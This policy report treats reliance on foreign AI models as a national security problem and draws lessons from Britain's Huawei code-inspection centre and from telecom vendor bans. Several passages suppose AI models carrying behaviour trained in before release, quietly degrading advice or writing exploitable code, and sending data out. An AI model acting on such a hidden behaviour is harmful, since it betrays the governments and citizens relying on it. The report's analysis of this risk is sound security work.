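# Dependence on foreign AI model providers as a national security problem

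## What it means for a government to depend on a foreign AI model

Governments use AI models to translate and draft documents, answer citizens' questions, review code and sort security alerts. Very few could make such a model themselves. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time, known as frontier models, come almost entirely from companies in the United States and China. A government elsewhere that builds a public service on one depends on a company it does not control and on a foreign state that can give that company orders. In this report, the provider state is the country whose law binds the company, and the dependent state is the country that uses a model it can neither produce nor legally control.

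Relying on a foreign AI model has benefits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it. Whether this reliance is a national security problem or only the ordinary risk of buying abroad depends on what it would allow the supplier and its government to do.

Dependence on a foreign AI model could expose a government to three basic kinds of harm. Denial means the government loses access to the model. Disclosure means someone reads data they should not have. A single prompt may contain a tax file or a draft treaty, and a few months of prompts would show an outsider what a ministry is worried about. Tampering means someone alters the model's outputs or the code around it, possibly without the government noticing. The model could then give slightly worse advice on one subject, or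 write software with a flaw that somebody else knows how to exploit.

### Four ways to get a model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model to get answers, which is called inference. Control over a model in use therefore depends on who holds the weights and who runs the machines, and governments have settled on four arrangements.

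Most governments that use a foreign model do so through the provider's own service. A ministry sends text over a network to servers that the company owns or rents, and the model there sends back an answer. The company can close the account or swap the model for a newer version that behaves differently. It can also read what the ministry sends, because a model in ordinary use works on unencrypted text, though a contract may forbid staff to look at it or keep it. Often a cloud company can cut off access too. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Buying the same model through several clouds does not spread the risk. When Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models in June 2026 after a US government order, customers on the major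 cloud platforms lost them at the same time, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

A foreign model can also run in a data centre inside the dependent state, and vendors compete hard for this business. Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) describes Nvidia "AI Factories" in more than 25 countries and an OpenAI programme for installing and customising its models locally. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes a government cloud in Abu Dhabi. The American company Oracle operates it with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, on an Emirati firm's infrastructure, so that sensitive data need not leave the emirate.

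Hosting a foreign AI model on domestic servers gives a government less control than it may hope. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that a foreign company can still access and manage data that is required to stay in the country. The US CLOUD Act also lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, wherever it is stored. According to Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), countries that build on American technology choose the configuration and the rules of use, but the chips, models and cloud remain American in origin or control. Who can switch off, read or change such a system depends on who has the administrator accounts and encryption keys and who approves the updates.

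Some providers go further and license a closed model to run on machines that the government owns and keeps off every outside network. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell "disconnected clouds" for such customers. Nobody abroad can then stop the model or read the prompts, unless the supplier's engineers come in to do maintenance. The supplier can still let the licence lapse or refuse the next version, in which case the model keeps working as it did on delivery while rival models improve. The developer can change the model's behaviour only through updates that the government installs, or through whatever it put into the weights before delivery. The provider's home government can also restrict delivery. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in January 2025 the United States put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, but a new administration rescinded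 the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

In the last arrangement, a government downloads a model whose developer has published the weights and runs it itself, so it needs no further consent from the supplier. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* reports that in April 2026 a free Chinese model, Kimi K2.6 from the start-up Moonshot AI, briefly led one ranking of these open-weight models. The developer cannot switch off the government's copy or see what its users type. But it can stop publishing new versions, and it could have trained a hidden behaviour into the weights before release. If the government lets the model act on the open internet, such a behaviour would have a way to send data out. The government also needs foreign chips to run the model. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). At one byte each,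 the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips.

| Arrangement | Denial | Disclosure | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service | Immediate | Provider can read prompts and answers | Provider can change the model at any time |
| Foreign model in a domestic data centre | Possible if a foreign firm administers the system | Possible through foreign administrators or legal orders | Possible through updates |
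| Licensed model on isolated government machines | Slow: the licence lapses or updates stop | Unlikely without physical access | Before delivery, or in updates the government installs |
| Downloaded open weights, run by the government | Copy is safe; new versions may not come | Unlikely while the machines stay offline | Before download |

### Leverage without an outage

A supplier state may gain from its position without doing any of these things. If a foreign government could shut down a country's benefits office by sending a letter, both governments will know this when they negotiate over tariffs or troops. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage an actor gains from its place in a network. For AI, Woodward and Rogoyski describe "alignment diplomacy", in which a provider state can ask for security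 commitments, or limits on technological cooperation with China, in return for continued access. The United Arab Emirates accepted terms of this kind in its partnership with the United States.

Leverage is harder to document than denial, because a quiet concession causes no outage. Evidence of it is likely to appear in what other states spend to escape it. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Although Europe had been allied to Washington for decades, it paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. With AI, secrecy adds to the worry. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, objects that a small group increasingly decides who may use frontier models, as a matter of national security and on terms outsiders cannot see.

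### Chokepoints and panopticons

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) uses the shape of networks to explain why only a few states hold this kind of power. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, so a few nodes become hubs, with far more ties than the others, and are hard to bypass. Firms build hubs because they are efficient, and states later find other uses for them. The paper's leading case is SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

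A state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. To do either, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to give the order. In 2019, Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could both cut countries off from SWIFT and watch what passed through it. On the internet, they judged that the United States could watch but not cut other countries off, because it had no domestic institutions for doing so.

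Hosted AI models fit this account well. Prompts from all over the world go to the servers of a few companies, mostly under one government's jurisdiction. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory directly, noting only that the hub is now a handful of products and the clouds that serve them. Farrell and Newman did not find that Washington had the means to exclude others from the internet, but the order of June 2026 suggests that export control law has given it the means to exclude them from AI models.

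Farrell and Newman's argument about networks such as SWIFT applies poorly to downloaded weights. They exclude goods that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, and a model file on a government's own disk is closer to such a good than to SWIFT. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a ministry can change models without persuading others to do the same. The ministry stays with a model because of its quality and the work involved in switching. James Landay of Stanford HAI compares that work to switching cable companies, except that a country's entire AI infrastructure depends on the provider.

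Dependence on an AI model adds a third risk, tampering, to those of blocking and surveillance. SWIFT carries messages that banks have written, but a model composes its own answers, so whoever controls it can also shape their content. A compromised model is therefore worse to depend on than a compromised payment network, at least for work in which nobody checks the answers.

### How concentrated the supply is

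Farrell and Newman were arguing against Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected global networks to develop several hubs and become less concentrated over time. AI is clearly concentrated, though the degree depends on the measure. According to CNAS, 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI is located in the United States and China, and companies from those two countries make virtually all of the top-ranked models. The 90 per cent figure is based on a May 2025 count by the research group Epoch AI, which found that about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China.

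That count is by location. By ownership, the American share is at least as large and the Chinese share is much smaller. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to a later Epoch AI estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. The location and ownership figures differ in date and coverage, so the gap between them does not show a Chinese decline. Ownership is probably the better guide for a dependent state, because legal orders follow the company. An American firm's data centre in Frankfurt counts as German by location but is still subject to US government orders.

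The supply of AI models is slightly less concentrated than the supply of chips. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, a vendor's own study from late 2025, found that seven countries had a model among the world's top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Israel. The country furthest behind trailed the leader by only 11 months. For chips, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

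National AI programmes often depend on foreign companies too. More than three-fifths of the projects that CNAS tracks disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Most states cannot afford to build a competitive model, so most national model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model, and three-fifths of these foreign base models are American, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Between April and August 2026, however, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent.

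### Intent, capacity and legal power

A large market share does not by itself make a supplier a threat. Governments deciding whether to let foreign companies build their telephone networks learned to separate three questions that public debate tends to confuse: whether the supplier intends harm, whether it has the technical ability to do harm, and whether its home government can compel it.

A provider may be ordered to cut off customers it wants to keep, or be unable to cut them off even if ordered to. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving its foreign customers in June 2026, but stopped because an order required it to. Moonshot is subject to Chinese law, but neither the company nor the Chinese government can access or disable a copy of its weights on an offline server in another country. A provider may also fail its customers without ill will or an order. Woodward and Rogoyski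 observe that the frontier laboratories are borrowing far more than they earn, and that some could cease trading.

Intent is the hardest of the three to establish and the quickest to change, as it can with a new owner or government. Legal power is easier to study because statutes are public, even where the orders made under them are secret, but a dependent state cannot amend another country's statutes. It has some control over capacity, because it can choose how the model is delivered. The Little Tech Association, a lobby for American start-ups, proposed a test along these lines in a July 2026 letter to US officials, which Woodward and Rogoyski discuss. The association argued that stricter rules in government systems might be justified for models that a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction develops, controls or remotely operates, but not for publicly available weights running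 on domestic machines, unless foreign control, remote access or exposure of data continues. The test suits the association's members, who want to keep building with Chinese open models, but it is still sensible for denial and disclosure. It does little about a flaw that the developer trained into the model before publication, because such a flaw can cause harm without continuing access.

Governments and their advisers have responded with four policies. Some would admit a foreign model only if the state's own experts can examine it and its updates. Others would exclude suppliers from distrusted states from sensitive systems, because they doubt that any examination finds everything. A third group wants to build AI systems under national control, so that the models behind essential services run on machines that no foreign company or government can command. A fourth would rely on allies and bind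 them with guarantees. A proposal in Just Security bases such an arrangement on the International Energy Agency, whose members hold emergency oil reserves and commit to act together when supply fails.

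## Inspect the supplier: source-code review centres

One argument for inspecting a foreign supplier instead of refusing it is that if a government bans one company, the country's telephone operators will buy from another, whose products may contain parts from the same factories. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, British officials' review of their own scheme for examining products from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, states that "virtually every telecommunications network worldwide incorporates foreign technology" and that most manufacturers have some equipment built in China, wherever their headquarters are.

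Inspection also protects against attackers other than the supplier's own government. Most weaknesses in software are mistakes, and anyone who finds a mistake can use it. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* described the flaws in Huawei's products as "capable of being exploited by a range of actors". When an inspector gets such a flaw repaired, criminals and all hostile intelligence services, not only China's, can no longer use it. A ban does not fix similar mistakes in the replacement products.

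A third argument is that a company has a reason to open its code to a country's experts while it wants to sell there, and loses that reason once the country shuts it out. The UK's National Security Adviser concluded in 2013 that a permanent centre inside Huawei was the best way to keep complete access to the company's products, code and engineers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the arm of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on computer security, still called the arrangement "the best way to manage the risk of Huawei's involvement" in 2019, even after its inspectors had found hundreds of flaws.

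A source-code review centre is a secure site where a government or its agents examine a foreign supplier's code. Britain's was probably the most thorough that any government has set up for a single company. It is also among the best documented, because its overseers published a report every year from 2015 to 2021.

### A Huawei laboratory that answered to GCHQ

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won a large part in a network upgrade by BT, the former state telephone company. Contracts with Vodafone, EE, O2, TalkTalk, Virgin Media and Sky followed. The government negotiated with Huawei over how to manage the risk, and in 2010 they agreed a set of arrangements. The most important was the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that November.

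Huawei owned and fully funded the centre and employed its staff, but their first obligation was to GCHQ. Each of them needed Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain requires of its own intelligence officers, and GCHQ sponsored the applications. The HCSEC Oversight Board noted that the managing director at the time, Andy Hopkins, had spent 40 years at GCHQ before joining Huawei. When he retired, a GCHQ director general chaired the panel that chose his successor, David Pollington of Microsoft, and Huawei then ratified the appointment in Shenzhen.

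Few people had both the skills and the background for the work. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications and made 12 offers, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016*. Nine people accepted, and one of them then withdrew. Recruitment agencies put forward another 67 people who did not meet the basic requirements for clearance. The centre had 30 staff in early 2016 and 39 at the end of 2020, a small team for examining one supplier's products. Britain had no equivalent centre for other suppliers.

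A laboratory paid by the company it inspects has an obvious conflict of interest. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee asked for an urgent review of the centre's effectiveness. The National Security Adviser carried it out that December, judged the centre sufficiently independent, and recommended a board to oversee it. The Oversight Board first met in 2014 under Ciaran Martin, then GCHQ's head of cyber security and later the first chief executive of the NCSC. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments, Huawei, BT and Vodafone. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ made the final decision if members disagreed. All seven of the Board's reports were unanimous, so Huawei's own representatives endorsed the criticisms in them.

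Every year the accountants Ernst & Young also audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, with a team that held the same clearances. They looked at budgets, hiring, planning and reporting, and left technical competence to GCHQ. They never found a major problem, only small lapses. In 2019, for example, three reports on low-impact flaws reached Huawei before they reached the government or the operators. In its *Annual Report 2021*, the HCSEC Oversight Board complained of a more serious restriction outside the audit, saying that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. Even so, the centre's published record does not suggest that it was serving Huawei's interests.

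### From source code to the equipment in the network

To plan each year's work, HCSEC, GCHQ and the operators ranked types of equipment by how much damage a compromise would do and how easily an attacker could reach the equipment. Huawei's market share was the only information specific to the company that they used in the ranking. They rated the radio equipment that connects mobile phones to the network as high risk. GCHQ, and later the NCSC, approved the plan. The aim was to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

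HCSEC then asked Huawei for the product and its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. Huawei had 30 days to deliver software and 12 weeks to deliver hardware, and often missed the hardware deadline.

In 2016, the HCSEC Oversight Board described two kinds of examination. In a product evaluation, staff tested a product on its own. They sent malformed messages to its external connections to see whether it would fail, checked it against Huawei's declared security settings, and ran tools over its code to look for known kinds of mistake. A solution evaluation was slower and more like a real attack. Staff rebuilt part of an operator's network in the laboratory, using the operator's own settings where possible, and attacked the weak points they expected to find. They planned only four of these a year.

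From 2012, HCSEC reported each flaw at the same time to the operators that used the product, to GCHQ so that it could judge the national risk, and to Huawei so that it could fix the flaw. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei so that Britain could protect itself first, as it did in 2019.

All this work depended on showing that the software in telephone exchanges came from the source code that the inspectors in Banbury had read. Equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a compiler and other tools produce from source code. To establish binary equivalence, which is proof that a binary came from the inspected source, HCSEC had to build the product itself from the source it held and compare the result with the version that Huawei released to customers. The two files could differ, but the inspectors had to be able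 to explain every difference. They could then check that the operators had installed that same release.

The proof shows only that the inspected source code corresponds to the product, and the HCSEC Oversight Board stressed that it gives no assurance about the quality or security of either. It also requires trust in the compiler, which can add instructions that are not in the source, so the inspectors had to examine Huawei's build tools as well as its code. Without the proof, however, a clean inspection shows only that the supplier can produce clean code for inspectors.

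### What the inspectors found

The Board's overall conclusion moved in one direction.

| Report | Overall conclusion | Binary equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Not achieved |
| 2016 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Not achieved, though early work showed promise |
| 2017 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Not achieved: Huawei could not repeat its own builds |
| 2018 | "Limited assurance" | One of four pilot products |
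| 2019 | "Limited assurance", no material progress | No operator could install the one successful product |
| 2020 | "Limited assurance", limited progress | Eight product builds |
| 2021 | Known flaws repaired, no overall improvement in quality | Eight product builds |

The first two reports were fairly positive. HCSEC completed five product evaluations in 2014 and ten in 2015, along with four solution evaluations each year. In 2014 it sent Huawei's developers more than 100 reports on security measures and worrying practices. In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board recorded a marked fall in basic errors over five years, although the code was still below good industry practice. But inspectors had found some of the flaws with publicly available scanning tools, and three flaws were serious enough to require action in live networks.

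The third report, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), again concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. But by then two problems had come to light that undermined much of the centre's work. The first was that HCSEC had not been reading all the code. When it first tried to establish binary equivalence, in 2011, it failed because staff at Huawei's headquarters were sending only the parts that corresponded to features British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017, ahead of schedule. Every new package contained more code than the old one. Huawei may have had no bad motive for leaving code out, but for about six years the inspectors had reviewed only the code it selected.

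The second problem was that Huawei could not build the same product twice and get the same result. NCSC and HCSEC asked it to analyse four products from different product lines, and all four had the fault. After much work on all sides, one could be built reliably. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* offered "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks, because there was no traceable path from the code in Banbury to the programs in the network. It also raised the concern that some of Huawei's equipment relied on another company's operating system, which would lose normal support in 2020, years before the equipment was due to be retired.

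The Board changed its wording after learning how little evidence supported its earlier confidence, not because inspectors had found Huawei to be more dangerous. In hindsight, "sufficiently mitigated" was too strong a phrase for 2015 and 2016, when nobody had shown that the inspected code was the code in use.

The 2019 report is the harshest and most detailed. *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a note by the American law firm Skadden, called it the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's security that any national government had yet made. HCSEC completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, up from 27 the year before, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. Many were severe and basic, such as default passwords and weak encryption. Inspectors had already reported some of them in earlier versions.

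To check whether Huawei was improving, the HCSEC Oversight Board had the centre compare two versions of the software in a 4G base station. One test concerned OpenSSL, a free library that many products use to encrypt traffic. A well-run product would contain one current copy. The older version contained 70 complete copies of four different releases and 304 partial copies of 14 releases. The newer version had only six complete and 17 partial copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

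Another test looked at how the base station copied data in memory. Older copying functions do not check whether the data fits in the space set aside for it, so an attacker who sends too much can overwrite whatever lies next to it and sometimes take control. Safe versions make the check, and Huawei's own rules required them. On a circuit board that handled traffic from the public network, the inspectors counted:

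| Type of function | Direct calls to safe versions | Direct calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying blocks of memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
| Copying text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| Formatting text | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

In places, the source code called a function with "safe" in its name, but a line elsewhere redirected the call to an unsafe version, so a reviewer who trusted the name would have approved the code. The Board thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

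The same report explained why binary equivalence kept failing. Huawei's build machines were cluttered with leftovers from previous builds. Some of its tools were long out of support, and some could produce different binaries from the same source. Components with identical version numbers had different contents. The NCSC and HCSEC concluded that Huawei should redesign its whole build process, and doubted that pursuing binary equivalence would be useful until it did. No British operator could install the single product that had passed, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

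Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on reform. The Board called the sum a proposed budget for "as yet unspecified activities" and noted that the company had made similar promises in 2012 with no visible result.

HCSEC completed 42 product evaluations in 2019 and found many more vulnerabilities than in 2018. The NCSC attributed the rise to better inspectors and a few very badly written components, not to a further decline in quality. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, the centre had now verified binary equivalence for eight product builds. But Huawei still achieved this through a special effort for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would last.

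An episode from 2019 shows how hard repairs could be. Inspectors found critical flaws in fixed-line broadband equipment, in code that handled messages directly from users, and operators had to take extraordinary measures to protect themselves. Huawei repaired the flaws on time, but in doing so it added a command that switched off the product's secondary defences. The Board described this as "a complete lack of security awareness".

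The pandemic cut the centre's product evaluations to 24 in 2020. By the end of the year, Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre had reported that year. Huawei and the operators had also updated or replaced just over half of the circuit boards with the outdated operating system, and nearly a quarter more had reached the end of their supported life. Even so, the HCSEC Oversight Board saw "no overall improvement" during the year towards the quality the NCSC expected.

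### Poor engineering and state interference

All these findings concern bad workmanship. The 2019 and 2020 reports both state that the NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. Both sides of the Huawei argument have overstated what the reports show. Skadden observed that the 2019 report strengthened US officials' concerns. That is true of their general case that Huawei's equipment was a risk, but the report contains no evidence of espionage. Huawei went further in the other direction when its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said in a response published on 1 April (Huawei, 2019) that the report confirmed the company's equipment had no backdoors, meaning deliberate hidden ways in.

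The Board had not confirmed this. The NCSC gave its view only of the defects that the inspectors had found, not of any they might have missed. For nearly every product, nobody had proved that the binary was built from the inspected source code, so nobody could rule out that equipment in the field contained different code. Careless code also makes a deliberate flaw harder to recognise. A missing length check looks the same whether a programmer forgot it or an intelligence service asked for it, and in a product with hundreds of such mistakes, one more would hardly stand out. A hostile state might not need to plant a flaw if it could learn of the existing ones before the customers did.

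### Was finding the flaws a success?

The NCSC defended the scheme against claims that the reports proved its failure, describing the discoveries as "an indication of the model working properly", and Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* used almost the same words. A scheme that found nothing in software of that quality would have been worthless. Operators knew far more about the weaknesses of their Huawei equipment than they would have without it, and the Board argued that this let them plan better protection. It insisted that limited assurance did not mean British networks were more vulnerable than the year before.

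Because the inspectors understood the defects fairly well, the NCSC could also, as a last resort, tell Huawei exactly how to repair equipment already in Britain. It did this once in 2019. The Board said it could give even limited assurance only because of the inspectors' understanding.

But if few flaws would have shown that Huawei was safe, and many flaws show that inspection works, then no result could count against the policy. A better measure is whether the supplier's behaviour changed, and here the record is mixed. Huawei usually fixed the particular faults that inspectors pointed out, sometimes well and sometimes in ways that added new ones. By the end of 2020 it had not changed how it wrote software, despite ten years of access to one of the world's largest markets for telecoms equipment, under oversight that the Board called "arguably the toughest and most rigorous" anywhere. British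 officials first demanded proper control of its code versions and build tools in 2010. HCSEC listed the remaining problems in a 2016 report, which Huawei rejected, and found the same problems again in 2018.

Inspection indirectly influenced the government's decision. The HCSEC Oversight Board had no power over what operators bought and no part in the policy changes of 2020. In May 2019 the United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named there, and a year later it tightened the rules on chips made with American technology. Huawei began to redesign its products around other components. The inspectors had been examining Huawei's equipment for ten years but had not yet seen the redesigned products, and the NCSC judged that it could no longer give sufficient assurance about some of them. This was the deciding concern. In July 2020 the government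 committed itself to removing Huawei from British 5G networks by 2027, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices* recounts.

### Microsoft and Kaspersky: reading rooms

Two other companies have offered to let governments inspect their code on a smaller scale. Microsoft began its Government Security Program in 2003, when several governments were considering free alternatives to Windows. At first, officials could read Windows source code but not change it or compile a working copy. Microsoft later opened secure rooms in cities including Brussels, Singapore and Beijing, where visitors could study the code more closely but not take it away.

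China joined the programme in its first year, but in May 2014 the central government excluded Windows 8 from its purchases of new computers. Microsoft responded by working with a state-owned company to develop a separate edition of Windows 10 for Chinese government customers. That suggests China wanted more control over the product than reading its source code gave it.

Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, turned to inspection under greater pressure. It announced its programme in October 2017, a month after the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove its products, and opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in 2018. Visitors could read the code of the main products, past updates and the rules for detecting viruses, but could not alter or remove anything. In an improvement on Microsoft's original offer, they could also compile the code and compare it with the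 version on sale, which is a form of binary equivalence. The US government kept its ban and later widened it.

| | HCSEC | Microsoft | Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examined the code | Permanent staff with British security clearance | Visiting government experts | Visiting government experts and customers |
| Building from source | Attempted from 2011; eight builds verified by 2020 | Not allowed at the start | Allowed at the centres |
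| Published findings | Yearly, by a government-led board | No regular public report | No regular public report by visitors |

Few governments, if any, appear to have dropped a restriction on either company because of what their experts read. Such access is probably more useful to governments that already want to buy and need to satisfy themselves, or their critics, that they have looked. But a visitor with a few days in a reading room will not find what 40 specialists with their own tools and a copy of the network took years to find in Huawei's equipment. Antivirus software is especially ill-suited to inspection by visit because it has deep access to the computer and receives new instructions many times a day.

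### Updates, future products and the supplier's consent

Every form of inspection examines a version that already exists. The British centre, HCSEC, tried to keep up with new versions, but Huawei's practices made this difficult. In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board warned that a small change in a version number did not always mean a small change in the code. In 2019 four British operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, with patches so large that HCSEC had to examine each version separately. Huawei maintained that all five came from a global product line, but the inspectors had no evidence of this and so could not rely on other countries' tests.

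Good results would not have carried over to later products either. The Board said in 2019 that a single good build would give "no confidence in the long-term security" of a product, and asked for steady improvement over many versions and several products. This standard judges the company's methods, on the reasonable assumption that an orderly process tends to keep producing orderly code. It is the closest inspection comes to predicting the quality of future code, and Huawei never met it. Even a supplier that did would have shown only that it was competent, and a competent company ordered to put malicious code in the next update would leave fewer traces.

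Inspection also depends on the supplier's continued help, and sometimes on that of other states. Huawei provided the code, the equipment and the budget. When the United States restricted exports to Huawei, the rules also covered HCSEC, its British laboratory, which then had trouble buying the tools it used to check Huawei's products. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company outside the sanctions, because they saw no other way to keep it running.

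Code inspection helps mainly against tampering, one of the three harms that a foreign supplier can do. It can also help against disclosure where data would leak through a flaw in the product, but not where the supplier runs the service itself. It cannot help against denial, because nobody can tell from source code whether a government will allow the next shipment. Inspection suits equipment that a buyer installs and keeps, provided the buyer can hold back updates until someone has examined them. It suits hosted AI models much less well, and even a government that holds a model's weights cannot read them as it would source code.

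## Exclude the supplier: bans on untrusted vendors

Governments that ban a supplier object that even a clean inspection cannot stop the supplier's home government from later ordering a change to the product. They seldom deny that inspection finds flaws. Before Australia's 2018 decision on 5G, officials at the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence agency, studied the problem from the attacker's side. Simeon Gilding, then a senior official there, later described the exercise. His staff, whose job was to break into foreign networks, asked what they could do if the law let them direct a company that supplied 5G equipment. They concluded that they could do a great deal, deny it plausibly, and count on the victim having spent too much to reverse its decision. They then drafted pages of protective measures but could not find a set that would keep such an attacker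 out.

A company that maintains a network sends it updates and engineers for ten years or more. The company's government can use that access as soon as it decides to, far sooner than the customer can replace the equipment. Advocates of exclusion conclude that customers should refuse an untrusted supplier before the first purchase. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, recalls that Congress's intelligence overseers warned about Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE in 2012. Small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it became a $5 billion programme.

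### What Chinese law can require

The legal argument rests mainly on China's National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help. Outside China, the law is usually read to mean that Huawei would have to obey an order to copy traffic or weaken a product, and could not tell its customers.

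Lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun disputed this reading in a 2018 declaration that Huawei submitted to the US telecoms regulator. They argued that no Chinese statute lets the state make a manufacturer plant backdoors, that Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of organisations, and that the law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that written legal limits give a company little protection when it cannot challenge the security services in an independent court. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, has criticised the foreign fixation on the law for a different reason. He argues that analysing the wording of Article 7 settles little because Beijing's hold over Chinese companies never depended on it.

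A more specific rule, which has drawn less attention, has since September 2021 required makers of network products in China to report newly found security flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in a 2023 paper for the Atlantic Council, traced how such reports can reach the Ministry of State Security. If a product has as many accidental flaws as the one British inspectors examined, early warning of them might be as useful to a spy as a backdoor.

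Other states also compel companies to help them. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government require American providers to hand over foreigners' communications. Australia passed a law compelling companies to give technical help in December 2018, less than four months after it banned Huawei. Defenders of exclusion answer that democracies publish limits on these powers and have courts where companies challenge them. The difference is real, but it reassures Americans and Australians more than the foreigners whose messages section 702 covers.

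A government's legal power to compel suppliers therefore cannot by itself justify banning Chinese suppliers and keeping American ones. The buyer also has to judge which government is likely to use that power against it, and a country that has no dispute with Beijing could read the same laws correctly and reach a different answer from Australia's.

### How governments wrote the telecom bans

On 23 August 2018, Australian ministers told carriers that using vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" might breach their duty to protect their 5G networks. The guidance named neither China nor Huawei, and a later government could apply the same test to another country without a new law. Huawei announced that the guidance shut out both it and ZTE. Carriers had barely begun to build 5G, so they had little equipment to remove, but the decision still reduced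 competition in Australia. TPG, an internet company that was building a new mobile network with Huawei equipment, abandoned the project in January 2019.

The United States began by restricting federal purchasing. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019, one of the annual laws that set military policy, names five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, the radio maker Hytera and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. From August 2019 it barred federal agencies from buying their equipment. A year later it also barred agencies from contracting with any company that used the equipment as a substantial part of its own systems, even for unrelated work, so a furniture supplier could lose its federal contracts for using Hikvision security cameras.

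Section 889 did not apply to private networks. In March 2020 Congress created a programme, known as "rip and replace", that pays smaller carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the approved costs came to almost $5 billion. From 2022 the regulator could therefore cover only about 40% of them, which delayed much of the work. In December 2024 Congress let the regulator borrow the remaining $3.08 billion. Carriers have a year from their first payment to finish, but the regulator has granted many extensions. The big American carriers had bought almost nothing from Huawei, so nearly all of this cost comes from smaller carriers at the edges of the national network.

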